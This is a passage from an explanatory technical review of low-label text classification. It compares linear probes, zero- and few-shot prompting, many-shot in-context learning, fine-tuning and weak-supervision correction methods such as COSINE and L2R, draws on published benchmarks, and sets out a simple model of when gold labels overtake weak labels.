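More elaborate probes have not clearly improved on logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues added sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of more interpretable features, to a set of five standard probing methods. The addition produced no meaningful average improvement at any training size from 2 to 1,024 examples. With 1,024 examples, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly, which is another case of the selection problem described in the previous section.

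### A prompt without examples is also a linear probe

Buckmann and Hill added a sentence to each text describing what kind of text it was, and a question about its class, so that the last token came just before the answer. On 12 of the 13 tasks where the probe eventually beat GPT-4, removing this wording meant that it needed more labels to do so or never did.

The wording helps because the model is then about to use h to choose an answer word. Its score for "positive" is l₊ = e₊·h, where e₊ is a vector fixed in pretraining, and its score for "negative" is l₋ = e₋·h. The model's answer is "positive" when

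(e₊ − e₋)·h > 0

A prompt without examples is therefore a linear probe with weights e₊ − e₋, which came from pretraining and cost no gold labels.

The company can use its labels to improve on these weights by fitting logistic regression to either the two scores l₊ and l₋ or the whole vector h. Fitting the scores mostly corrects a bias towards one answer, while fitting h also uses information that the answer words don't capture. Buckmann and Hill tried both and found that fitting h was more accurate. But a probe that learns all 4,096 weights from scratch doesn't use the information in e₊ − e₋, which can be a serious loss when there are very few labels.

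### Examples in the prompt

For in-context learning, the company puts labelled reviews into the prompt ahead of the one it wants to classify. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) gives a typical format for BANKING77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 kinds of request. The prompt states the task and lists the permitted categories. Next come the example questions with their categories, then the new question and instructions for formatting the answer.

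Small changes in prompt format matter. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares a minimal prompt with one that includes instructions. On SST-2's film-review sentences, the untuned version of Llama 3.1 gave the labels "negative" and "positive" probabilities of about 0.006 and 0.019 with the minimal prompt, so almost all of the probability went to words that weren't labels. With the instructions, the two probabilities rose to about 0.228 and 0.298.

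"Positive" also had the higher score under both prompts. Calibration is a way to remove such a bias. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, when the review is blank. The company can then divide the odds of "positive" for every real review by 1.5. A review originally at 55% drops to 45%, so its label changes to negative. This needs no gold labels, but a blank review gives only a rough estimate of the bias on real ones.

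The order of the examples is harder to deal with. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders, each may give a different accuracy, and the company has no spare labels for comparing them. The choice of examples also matters, and it accounts for most of the variance in the experiments by Pecher and colleagues. The company can at least average the predictions from several random selections and orders.

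### Whether the labels in the prompt have to be correct

In 2022, Min and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that replacing the correct labels in prompts with random ones often lowered accuracy only slightly. They argued that examples help mainly by showing the model which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how to format the answer. This seemed to show that the labels themselves have little effect. If so, the company could fill its prompt with rule-labelled reviews and save the expert's fee.

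Later experiments found that labels can matter a great deal. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, summarises work by Wei and colleagues, who used deliberately wrong labels in some prompts and labels with unrelated meanings in others. Larger models could better override what they had learned in pretraining and follow the examples, while small models relied more on the labels' usual meanings.

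The two results are mostly compatible. Random labels give a model no consistent rule to follow, so it can fall back on what it learned in pretraining, which works well on a familiar task. But when labels are consistently wrong, a strong model can learn the wrong rule from them. Keyword rules make consistent mistakes, so they would probably do more harm in a strong model's prompt than random errors. The model also needs correct labels to learn the company's own conventions, such as counting a lukewarm review as negative, because it can't have learned these in pretraining.

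### Hundreds or thousands of examples

Early models had room for only a few examples in the prompt. Context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once) have since grown, so a prompt can now hold a whole training set. Agarwal and colleagues popularised this method as many-shot in-context learning in 2024 and reported gains over short prompts on a wide range of tasks.

The benefit of adding in-context examples varies by model. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested image tasks and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro improved roughly log-linearly, so each doubling of the number of examples raised performance by about the same amount. GPT-4o also improved on most datasets, but much less steadily.

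The benefit of adding examples also varies by task. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tests whether models can detect illicit promotion. On the two-class version, most of the gain came from the first 16 to 32 examples. When the models had to distinguish several classes, they were still improving at 128. This makes sense, because 128 examples divided among many classes leave only a few for each.

BANKING77 is an extreme case. *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024) reports accuracy with one to five examples of each class in the prompt:

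| Model | 77 examples | 154 | 231 | 308 | 385 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 32K version | 30.2 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 | 77.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 43.6 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

The 32K version of Llama 2 gained 47 points, while GPT-4o lost 9. Several other models scored close to zero at every length. A company that puts all its labels in the prompt could therefore get a worse classifier than if it had used a fifth of them.

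*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reported more optimistic results. On many datasets with large numbers of classes, performance kept improving as the prompt grew to thousands of examples. With more than 2,000 examples, it approached and sometimes exceeded the performance of models fine-tuned on thousands of examples from the same dataset. Performance was also less sensitive to the order of the examples in longer prompts, although grouping them by class could reduce accuracy.

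Bertsch and colleagues also examined where the gains came from. Using only the labelled examples most similar to each new input worked very well in short prompts but had less advantage in long ones, which probably contained similar examples anyway. They then changed the model so that each example in the prompt could draw only on nearby text, while the new input could still draw on everything, and performance barely changed. A workshop version of the paper concludes that most of the gain comes from looking back at similar examples rather than from learning the task.

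*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) supports this view. It finds that in-context learning behaves similarly to ordinary classifiers trained on the same examples when those examples are highly relevant to the new input. If a long prompt works partly as a lookup table, it should help most with many narrow classes, where a near match is enough to determine the label. It should help less with tasks like sentiment classification, where two reviews can share most of their words and have opposite labels.

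### The three methods on the same labels

*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with fine-tuning, using RoBERTa-large and the same training labels for every method. The table gives average percentage accuracy on 11 text-classification tasks. "Template" means a fill-in-the-blank sentence like those described in the previous section.

| Method | 64 labels | 128 labels | 512 labels |
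|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated answer words, no fitted classifier | 87.3 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| Linear probe on the text alone | 77.3 | 81.6 | 87.2 |
| Linear probe on the text in a template | 86.5 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a new head | 87.8 | 90.7 | 93.2 |
| LoRA | 88.4 | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 91.9 | 92.8 | 93.9 |

The plain probe needed 512 gold labels to match RoBERTa's performance with no fitted classifier, because it had to learn from those labels what the answer words already supplied. Prompt-based fine-tuning starts from those answer words and can also change the model's internal representation. It had the highest average at every label count in the table.

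Uddin and colleagues removed much of the probe's deficit by combining many probes. Their method probes the model at 12 layers using several templates, fits 113 candidate classifiers and starts some of them from the answer-word scores. It averaged 91.3% with 64 labels and 93.8% with 512, close to prompt-based fine-tuning, but it has to run the model 17 times for each new text.

There are two reasons for some caution about these scores. Every method chose its settings using up to 1,024 further labels, so the "64 labels" column used 1,088 on most tasks. Also, Claude, working as an AI agent, designed the new method and ran the experiments, and it had access to test results on these 11 tasks while revising the design. A smaller follow-up avoids the first problem by using 16 labels per class for training and another 16 for choosing settings. Prompt-based fine-tuning averaged 90.5% on the 11 tasks,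 the combined probes 90.0%, LoRA 86.2% and fine-tuning with a new head 84.7%. On six tasks that were not used in designing the method, prompt-based fine-tuning led the combined probes by 1.4 points.

The IMDb results are directly relevant to the company's decision. RoBERTa-large scored 91.4% with calibrated answer words and no fitted classifier. With 64 training labels, it scored 91.3% when fine-tuned with a new head and 91.4% with prompt-based fine-tuning. A majority vote of the five keyword rules was right 73.9% of the time. A model trained on the rules' labels can be more accurate than the rules, but it would have to beat them by 17.5 points to match what RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, scored with only a template.

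Uddin and colleagues did not test in-context examples, but Pecher and colleagues did, with models including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The next table shows how many labels a fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa-base needed to overtake the best prompted model on average.

| Task | Prompt without examples | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (SNIPS), 7 classes | 30 | 50 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia), 14 classes | 40 | 50 |
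| Question types (TREC), 6 classes | 30 | 250 |
| News topics (AG News), 4 classes | 40 | 300 |
| Same meaning or not (MRPC), 2 classes | 350 | 375 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA), 2 classes | 350 | 500 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), 2 classes | 4,250 | 5,000 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2), 2 classes | 350 | 9,000 |

Pecher and colleagues report that small models need about 100 labels to catch up with prompted models, on average across their comparisons. The median for catching up with the best prompted model is higher, at about 195 labels when the prompt has no examples and 340 when it does, and the range is so wide that no single figure is much use. The small models caught up quickly on topics and commands, but needed thousands of labels for sentiment. They would probably need more now, since today's prompted models are stronger than GPT-4o mini.

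Prompting was also at a disadvantage in this experiment because Pecher and colleagues used one prompt for every model, after optimising it for Mistral 7B. The results of prompting with examples also varied a lot between runs. On SNIPS, fine-tuning did better on average from 50 labels upward, but a good run of the prompted model could beat a bad run of the model fine-tuned on all 15,000 labels.

This compares small fine-tuned models with large prompted ones, so it doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of model size. When Pecher and colleagues fine-tuned the larger models, the fine-tuned versions needed only a small number of labels to consistently beat the prompted ones.

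Mosbach and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning and in-context examples using models of the same size. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarises their finding that, with few examples, the two methods generalised about equally well to classification data from outside the training domain. An earlier belief that prompting generalises better may have come partly from weak fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one previous comparison fine-tuned for a single epoch and another for two to five, far fewer than the 20 that Mosbach's earlier work recommends for small datasets.

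In their own experiments, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples and compared it with the original model, which had at most seven examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned model did better on most tasks, but sentiment was again an exception, with slightly worse results on Amazon reviews. They trained for only two epochs, so better settings might have changed that result.

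There is less evidence comparing linear probes with in-context examples. Buckmann and Hill cite work by Cho and colleagues in which linear probes beat in-context learning on 12 classification tasks. That work used GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are much weaker at in-context learning than current models, so the ranking may not hold today.

The broadest review, *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022, since updated to cover methods published up to May 2026), favours fine-tuning when there are enough labels. It found that prompted generative models generally did not beat smaller fine-tuned ones. It recommends a frozen generative model with examples or reasoning when labels are scarce, and says that the number of labels at which fine-tuning becomes the better choice depends on the task. It also found that published accuracies for the same BERT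 model on the same data differed by up to 13 points, partly because of different learning rates.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

All of these comparisons use public datasets, so they may share the familiarity problem from the previous section, and its effect may differ between models and methods. Pecher and colleagues found that Llama 3 with examples in the prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on SNIPS and nearly as well on TREC, but much worse on AG News and SST-2. They suggest that Llama 3's pretraining data included some of these datasets and not others, although they couldn't confirm this.

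Film reviews are especially prone to contamination because reviews on the web often appear beside a star rating. A model may therefore have learned a review's text and rating together, even if it never trained on the benchmark file. This could help explain why prompting without examples does so well on sentiment, and it would make the gold-only baseline score higher on film reviews than on the company's unpublished reviews.

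*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* avoids contamination by using formal languages, which are sets of artificial strings generated from known rules. But this also removes the general knowledge that makes a pretrained model useful with 100 labels. For a practical comparison of weak-label methods, unpublished text or text written after the model's training date is a better test.

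Contamination does less harm to a comparison between a corrected model and a gold-only baseline when both start from the same pretrained model, because both may benefit from it. But if that model has already memorised the answers, neither gold nor weak labels can add much, so every correction method will look unnecessary.

### The strongest baseline at 10, 100 and 1,000 labels

With 10 labels, the most dependable baseline is a strong model with the labeled examples in its prompt. This avoids the risk of a failed training run, and the model can still use everything it learned about the answer words in pretraining. A linear probe is a poor choice with so few labels. Probes averaged 69% in Buckmann and Hill's tests, while GPT-4 scored 77% with no examples. If the company can afford to fine-tune a model with at least 7 billion weights, Pecher and colleagues' results suggest that using LoRA and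 also putting the same labeled examples in the prompt can do better than prompting alone.

With 100 gold labels, the best choice is usually to fine-tune the strongest available model on inputs formatted as prompts. On some tasks, such as sentiment, a good prompt alone may already match fine-tuning, and in that case a paper on weak-label correction should report both prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. A linear probe with a prompt template is a third option that takes little compute, and it makes sense when many tasks have to share one frozen model.

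With 1,000 labels, fine-tuning is the natural default, and choosing settings is less of a problem because the company can set aside some labels to test them. A long prompt can still compete when there are many classes. On BANKING77, 1,000 labels is only about 13 per class, and Bertsch and colleagues found that fine-tuning needs more data than in-context learning to outperform it.

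## Head-to-head tests that train on the validation labels

To show whether the company's 20,000 rule-labelled reviews are worth having, an experiment has to give a weak-label method and a gold-only baseline the same gold labels. Comparing fine-tuning, probes and prompts with one another doesn't show this. Roberts and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2022 with methods that write labelling rules automatically, and Zhu and colleagues ran a more thorough one in 2023 with methods that correct the errors of existing rules. The gold-only baseline won most of the comparisons in both. The models are now old, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

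### The datasets and methods

Zhu and colleagues took eight English datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark that supplies weak labels for training and correct labels for validation and testing. Four are ordinary classification tasks on film reviews (IMDb), business reviews (Yelp), news topics (AGNews) and question types (TREC). In SemEval and ChemProt, the model must name the relation between two things in a text, such as a chemical and a protein. CoNLL-03 and OntoNotes test named-entity recognition, or finding the names of people, places, organisations and so on.

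The comparison covered five methods, all starting from RoBERTa-base, with results averaged over five random seeds. The simplest was fine-tuning on the weak labels alone. L2R ("learning to reweight") uses gold labels to decide how much each weak label should count, and MLC uses them to train a second model that rewrites the weak labels. BOND and COSINE are self-training methods that use gold labels only to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

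Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, introduced L2R. At each step it takes a batch of weakly labelled examples and a batch of gold ones, and estimates which of the weak labels would help the model on the gold examples. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on weak example i, which is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises this loss fastest, and let ḡ be the average gradient on the gold batch. The weight of example i is

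wᵢ = max(0, gᵢ·ḡ) / Σₖ max(0, gₖ·ḡ)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a step that fits the weak label also lowers the loss on the gold examples. Suppose three reviews have dot products of 6, 2 and −5. L2R gives them weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, then takes the real training step. The third review might be a negative one that a rule labeled positive. The extra calculation makes training take about three times as long.

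L2R's gold examples are called a validation set, but they shape every training step. Ren and colleagues considered training on them directly and argued that it would overfit severely. Their experiments supported this. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, with 40% of the training labels corrupted and 10 correctly labelled images per class, a network trained only on the correct labels scored 15.9%, where guessing gives 10%. L2R scored 86.7%. But these networks started from random weights, so the one trained only on correct labels had to learn everything from 100 images. In the same experiment, a network that trained on the corrupted labels, stopped early and then trained on the 100 correct ones scored 85.2%, an early hint that weak-then-gold training can work.

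*Customer Sentiment Analysis using Weak Supervision for Customer-Agent Chat* (2021) describes COSINE's two stages. The model first trains on the weak labels, then on its own predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. A contrastive loss pulls together the internal vectors of texts that the model puts in the same class and pushes apart those of texts in different classes. Another term discourages extreme confidence, so that a wrong prediction does less damage when the model trains on it. At the time, COSINE had the best results on WRENCH.

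These additions bring more settings to choose. The ranges that Zhu and colleagues searched allow 216 combinations for COSINE, compared with 9 for ordinary fine-tuning. It is hard to choose reliably among that many combinations with a small validation set.

### Choosing settings without gold labels

The case for correction would be strongest if the company could skip the expert altogether. Zhu and colleagues tested this by choosing each method's settings in three ways: with correct validation labels, with validation labels from the same rules that labelled the training set, and at random. They measured success by the relative gain over the rules themselves,

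G = (P − P₀) / P₀

where P is the trained model's score on the test set and P₀ is the score of the rules' own labels. The IMDb rules score 73.9%, so a model that scores 81.2% has a gain of about 10%.

With correct validation labels, every method generalised better than the rules, and COSINE and L2R gained more than fine-tuning on weak labels alone. When the rules produced the validation labels, the methods did no better than with randomly chosen settings and barely outperformed the rules, so the company would have done nearly as well by applying its keyword rules directly to new reviews.

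One would expect this if rule-made validation labels favor models that copy the rules. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the share of wrong labels could use it to choose some settings, so a method might still work without a validation set.

In most cases the methods needed only a handful of gold labels to beat the rules, and the benefit levelled off at about 30 labels per class, or 200 sentences for named entities. On IMDb, every method except L2R kept improving as the validation set grew. WRENCH's own validation sets contain as many as 12,000 examples.

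### The same labels used for training

On those full validation sets, plain fine-tuning beat six correction methods in all but one case. Fine-tuning used the same fixed settings throughout, while each correction method had its settings chosen on those validation labels. But a company with thousands of gold labels would have little reason to use keyword rules, so the result on smaller sets is more useful.

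Zhu and colleagues drew 5 to 50 labels per class, or 50 to 500 labeled sentences for named-entity recognition. They used these to validate COSINE. They trained the gold-only baselines on the same labels for 6,000 steps and kept the final model. One baseline was full fine-tuning with a new head, and the others changed fewer weights: LoRA, adapters (small layers inserted into the frozen model) and BitFit (which changes only the bias terms).

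The next table shows roughly when a gold-only baseline overtook COSINE. The rules' score is the accuracy of their majority vote or, for named entities, an F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of marked names that are right.

| Dataset | Weakly labelled examples | Rules' score | Gold labels needed to beat COSINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, 2 classes | 20,000 | 73.9 | 20 or fewer |
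| Yelp, 2 classes | 30,000 | 73.3 | 20 or fewer |
| TREC, 6 classes | 5,000 | 62.6 | 60 or fewer |
| AGNews, 4 classes | 96,000 | 81.2 | about 80 |
| SemEval, 9 classes | 1,700 | 77.3 | about 90–180 |
| ChemProt, 10 classes | 13,000 | 55.1 | about 100–200 |
| CoNLL-03, 4 types of name | 14,000 | 60.4 | 50 sentences or fewer |
| OntoNotes, 18 types of name | 115,000 | 58.9 | 400 sentences |

Ten labels per class were enough on three of the four ordinary classification tasks. The exception was AGNews, whose rules were the most accurate of the eight sets. With 20 labels per class on AGNews, COSINE still led LoRA by about a point, but adapters were ahead of it. COSINE led on most tasks at the smallest label counts, around five per class.

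OntoNotes needed the most gold labels. Labelling 400 of its sentences takes more work than labelling 400 film reviews, because a sentence can contain several names, but 400 sentences are only about 0.3% of the weakly labelled set.

The crossover counts slightly favour the baseline, because they come from whichever form of fine-tuning did best on the test set. Choosing LoRA in advance would have meant needing more than 80 labels on AGNews. But none of the baselines used a prompt, although prompts help most when labels are few. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve. They point out that others had reached 85.9% on AGNews by putting four labelled examples in a prompt, while COSINE needed 20 validation labels to reach 84.2%. The prompted model was GPT-3, which is far larger than RoBERTa-base, so the difference isn't due to the method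 alone.

### Weak labels first, gold labels second

In the tests so far, the gold-only baseline trained on the gold labels, while COSINE used them only for validation. To remove that difference, Zhu and colleagues trained the models from weak-only fine-tuning, L2R and COSINE on the gold labels for another 6,000 steps each. They used the same labels for validation in the first phase and training in the second, so they needed no extra gold labels.

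The second phase, fine-tuning on the gold labels, usually helped, even with five labels per class. L2R gained least and got worse on Yelp and OntoNotes, perhaps because it had already used the gold labels throughout the first phase. Weak-only fine-tuning gained most, and after the second phase it matched or beat L2R and COSINE on all eight tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels and then on the gold labels could therefore have provided nearly all the benefit of the weak labels. L2R took 1.2 hours to train on the IMDb weak labels, compared with 0.2 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

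Zhu and colleagues also tried mixing the gold examples into the weak training set, and filling half of every batch with gold examples. Both usually did worse than training on the weak labels first and then the gold ones, sometimes by a large margin. In the company's case, 100 gold reviews mixed with 20,000 weak ones would make up only 0.5% of the data. Half-gold batches would raise that share, but the model would still be training on the rules' mistakes until the end.

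In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) later reimplemented the comparison on the six datasets that don't involve named entities. Each cell in the next table gives the original percentage score, then the replication's. Many of the original scores are rounded to the nearest point. The SemEval validation set is too small for 50 labels per class, so its right-hand figures use at most about 20.

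| Dataset | Gold-only, 5 per class | Weak-only, 5 | Weak-then-gold, 5 | Gold-only, 50 per class | Weak-only, 50 | Weak-then-gold, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 70.5 / 63.0 | 79.5 / 81.9 | 79.7 / 79.4 | 88.0 / 86.8 | 81.8 / 84.6 | 86.4 / 88.9 |
| Yelp | 74.0 / 76.7 | 76.0 / 84.3 | 84.0 / 91.5 | 95.0 / 94.7 | 82.0 / 86.8 | 91.0 / 94.3 |
| TREC | 63.0 / 60.3 | 64.0 / 66.2 | 84.0 / 81.5 | 93.0 / 91.1 | 68.0 / 67.8 | 94.0 / 91.0 |
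| AGNews | 77.0 / 76.9 | 84.0 / 86.3 | 84.1 / 82.0 | 88.0 / 87.5 | 87.2 / 85.9 | 88.2 / 87.1 |
| SemEval | 72.0 / 74.7 | 76.0 / 83.6 | 84.0 / 86.8 | 86.2 / 85.5 | 82.0 / 83.7 | 91.0 / 91.6 |
| ChemProt | 42.0 / 42.0 | 51.0 / 51.8 | 59.0 / 57.3 | 72.0 / 70.7 | 55.0 / 58.3 | 73.0 / 73.7 |

Both sets of results show the same main pattern. With 5 labels per class, weak-only fine-tuning beat the gold-only baseline on all six tasks, and weak-then-gold training beat that baseline by 5 to 21 points. With 50 labels per class, the gold-only baseline beat weak-only fine-tuning on all six tasks.

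The two studies agree less about whether weak labels are still worth having when there are 50 gold labels per class. Zhu and colleagues found that the best use of weak labels added less than 1% on six of their eight datasets. In the replication, training on weak labels and then gold labels beat the gold-only baseline by 2.1 points on IMDb, 3.0 on ChemProt and 6.1 on SemEval, and was within half a point of the baseline on the other three datasets.

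The IMDb columns for 50 labels per class match the company's position almost exactly. Weak-then-gold training scored 1.6 points lower than training on the expert's 100 labels alone in the original experiment, and 2.1 points higher in the replication. The gold-only score in the replication had a standard deviation of 3 points, so the results don't show a clear difference from the rules. Both scores are below what Uddin and colleagues got from the larger RoBERTa with only a template.

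Zhang and colleagues also tried other label counts on the six tasks. On four of them, the gold-only baseline matched the best use of the weak labels with fewer than 200 gold labels in total. They attribute this to the tasks being too easy, and they built a harder benchmark, BoxWRENCH, on which weak labels remain useful at higher gold-label counts.

### Why weak-then-gold training works

To find out why a model trained only on the rules' labels can beat the rules, Zhu and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining. They took three versions of RoBERTa, pretrained on 1 million, 10 million and (by their count) 100 billion words, and fine-tuned each on weak labels. During fine-tuning, they compared each model's predictions on the test set with both the correct labels and the rules' labels.

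The models with little pretraining fitted the rules' labels faster than the correct ones, and struggled to beat the rules at any point. The fully pretrained model agreed better with the correct labels than with the rules' labels early in training, even though it was never trained on a correct label. Later its predictions moved closer to the rules' labels. The model pretrained on 10 million words has the same architecture as the fully pretrained one, so model size doesn't explain the difference between them.

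Pretraining seems to make general features of language easier to learn than a list of keywords. A model that already represents the difference between praise and complaint can use that difference to fit most of the rules' labels. To fit the rest, it has to learn that "talented" means positive even in a hostile review, which takes longer. Stopping training before then therefore keeps the model from learning many of the errors that the correction methods were designed to handle.

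In the second diagnostic experiment, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of gold examples in the second phase whose gold label matched the weak label. Accuracy was best when about half matched and fell substantially when more than 70% did. With no matches, the model still did fairly well on most datasets, but not on TREC. An example whose labels match can reinforce whatever shortcut produced the weak label, while a mismatch is evidence against that shortcut.

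The company would need extra labeling to build a set of reviews in which half the rules' labels are wrong. Its rules are right about 74% of the time, so 100 random reviews would include about 26 that the rules label wrongly. To find 50, the expert would have to label about 190 reviews, and discarding the surplus correctly labeled ones would waste most of the extra work. Sending the expert reviews on which a pretrained model disagrees with the rules might be cheaper, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test that.

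### Limits and later tests

Zhu and colleagues worked only in English, where strong pretrained models exist, and they expect weak labels to be more useful in languages without such models. Most of their weak labels came from simple rules such as keyword searches. Labels from a large language model, or from the links between web pages, may have different errors. They also note that a rule writer has to understand the task and be able to turn that understanding into a program, while an annotator only has to label examples, which favours the baseline.

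Later evidence from other tasks is thinner. *From Ultra-Fine to Fine* (2023) assigns detailed types to names in the OntoNotes collection. A model fine-tuned on 675 human-labelled examples outperformed two methods trained on large weakly labelled sets, including a method that automatically corrects wrong labels. But the fine-tuned model had already been trained on a related typing task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the 675 labels. Annotation also took more work than labelling 675 examples, because the annotator searched up to 100 candidates for each type to find at most 10 correct examples.

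*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) tests whether weak labels help a model predict which of two answers people prefer. When the model had 7,236 or 14,472 of the original human labels, adding weak labels did not improve its predictions. With 2,895 human labels, the best amount of weak data raised the F1 score from 53.8% to 54.7%. These scores are so low that the experiment provides little evidence about tasks a model can do well.

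### Rules generated from 100 labels

For AutoWS-Bench-101, Roberts and colleagues gave every method the same 100 gold labels and asked whether it should use them to generate more labels or simply train a classifier. They tested three automated methods on ten datasets:

- Snuba trains many small classifiers on different features of the labelled examples. Each may abstain when it isn't confident, and Snuba keeps those that work well together as labelling functions. The benchmark includes the usual version, in which each function votes for a single class, and one whose functions can choose among all the classes.
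- Interactive weak supervision (IWS) normally asks a person which candidate functions look useful. The benchmark replaced the person with an automatic accuracy threshold.
- GOGGLES groups examples by similarity and uses the gold labels to decide which group belongs to which class.

The main gold-only baseline was logistic regression. Another baseline was CLIP, an image model that classifies a picture without gold labels by comparing it with a written description of each class. The trained methods could use raw features, a compressed version of them, or the outputs of one of two pretrained image models. For text, the raw features came from a frozen BERT, so logistic regression on them is a linear probe. The table gives each method's percentage accuracy with the features that worked best for it.

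| Dataset | Best automated method | Logistic regression | CLIP, no gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 68.9 | 79.7 | 58.2 |
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 56.3 | 73.1 | 9.0 |
| Digits projected onto a sphere | 31.0 | 25.4 | 20.7 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 78.9 | 68.6 | 69.9 |
| Heart recordings | 42.4 | 47.0 | not applicable |
| Turbulence in fluids | 97.7 | 100.0 | 63.1 |
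| Malware | 75.6 | 74.9 | not applicable |
| YouTube comment spam | 78.4 | 89.2 | 47.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 72.2 | 78.7 | 52.2 |
| IMDb reviews | 60.7 | 64.7 | 50.1 |

Logistic regression wins on seven datasets and the automated methods on three. CLIP wins on none, although it beats logistic regression on CIFAR-10. Picking the best result after the fact favours the automated methods, because they had up to 16 combinations of method and features, while logistic regression had four.

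Two of the three automated wins are also weaker than they look, because the winning method abstained on many examples. The winner on the spherical digits labelled only 15% of them. Its 31% accuracy must therefore cover only the digits it labelled, which means it correctly labelled fewer than 5% of the total. On CIFAR-10, the winner labelled 72% of the photographs. The winner on the malware data labelled every example, but its margin was only 0.7 points.

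The benchmark scores the generated labels, but in practice people would train another model on them. That model could label the remaining examples and might be more accurate than its training labels, as the models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments were. A lead of 10 points or more, as on YouTube spam, would be hard to overturn this way, but the 4-point lead on IMDb might not be.

Automated rules also contain less new information than hand-written ones. A person who writes a rule about the word "talented" adds knowledge that isn't in the 100 labels, while Snuba has only those labels and the features to work with. Hand-written rules can still perform worse. On a basketball video dataset, they had an F1 score of 43.2, compared with 62.6 for Snuba's rules and 65.0 for ordinary supervised training. In the one test of whether more gold labels help Snuba, going from 100 to 1,000 on MNIST brought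 no improvement, which suggests that the algorithm was limiting its performance.

Roberts and colleagues considered only one model of this kind, CLIP, which they list as a limitation. This matters most for text. On IMDb, CLIP compared each review with the words "Negative" and "Positive" and did no better than guessing, so its score doesn't show how well prompting a language model would work. The BERT probe was also weak, scoring 64.7% on IMDb with 100 labels, while Buckmann and Hill's probe of Llama 2 reached 90% on film reviews with the same number. The two experiments may not have used the same reviews, but the 25-point difference is much larger than the 4 points that separated the BERT probe from the best automated method.

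## How many gold labels it takes to catch up with weak labels

In the 2023 tests by Zhu and colleagues, the gold-only baseline overtook COSINE with 20 labels or fewer on film reviews but needed 400 sentences on one named-entity task. A simple model with made-up numbers helps explain why the number of labels needed varies so much.

### A simple model of the crossover

Suppose the gold-only baseline's error rate with n gold labels is

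e₀ + c/n

where e₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited gold labels, and c reflects how much the model still has to learn from labels. A model trained on unlimited weak labels has an error rate of

e₀ + b

where b is the extra error it picks up from systematic mistakes in those labels. If a keyword rule marks every review containing "talented" as positive, another million reviews labelled by that rule will contain the same mistake, so b doesn't shrink. The two error rates are equal when c/n = b, which puts the crossover point at

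n* = c/b

With c = 5 and b = 0.05, the systematic mistakes lower accuracy by 5 points, and the crossover is at 100 gold labels. With 50 labels, the baseline would be 10 points below its best possible accuracy, and with 200 it would be 2.5 points below.

Better pretraining lowers c because the model has less left to learn from the labels. If c fell from 5 to 1 and b stayed the same, the crossover would fall from 100 labels to 20. On film reviews there may be almost nothing left to learn, since 64 labels didn't improve on RoBERTa-large's score with only a template. Pretraining can also lower b, because it makes a model slower to learn the rules' mistakes. If b and c fell by the same factor, the crossover wouldn't move.

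A task with many classes has a higher c because the model has to learn each class largely from its own examples. If each class needs 10 labels, two classes need 20 and 77 classes need 770. Uneven class sizes raise the total further, because an expert labeling randomly chosen examples has to read about 1,000 to find 10 from a class that makes up 1% of the data. Specialist subjects probably raise c as well, since pretraining data contains less about them.

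The c/n curve is an assumption. If the error fell as c/√n instead, the crossover would be at (c/b)² gold labels, and halving the rules' systematic error b would quadruple that number rather than double it.

### What random mistakes cost

More weak labels do help if the mistakes are random, because random mistakes average out. Suppose the company codes positive as +1 and negative as −1, and wants the average gold label μ in a group of similar reviews. If each weak label is flipped with probability r, the weak labels average (1 − 2r)μ. Dividing by 1 − 2r recovers μ but also multiplies the sampling error by 1/(1 − 2r). Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the company needs about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many weak labels as gold labels to estimate μ equally well.

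| Share of labels flipped at random | Value of one weak label, in gold labels | Value of 10,000 weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 6,400 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 400 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The approximation works best when the group has a mix of positive and negative reviews. If nearly all are positive, a few gold labels already give a precise average, so weak labels are worth less than the table suggests.

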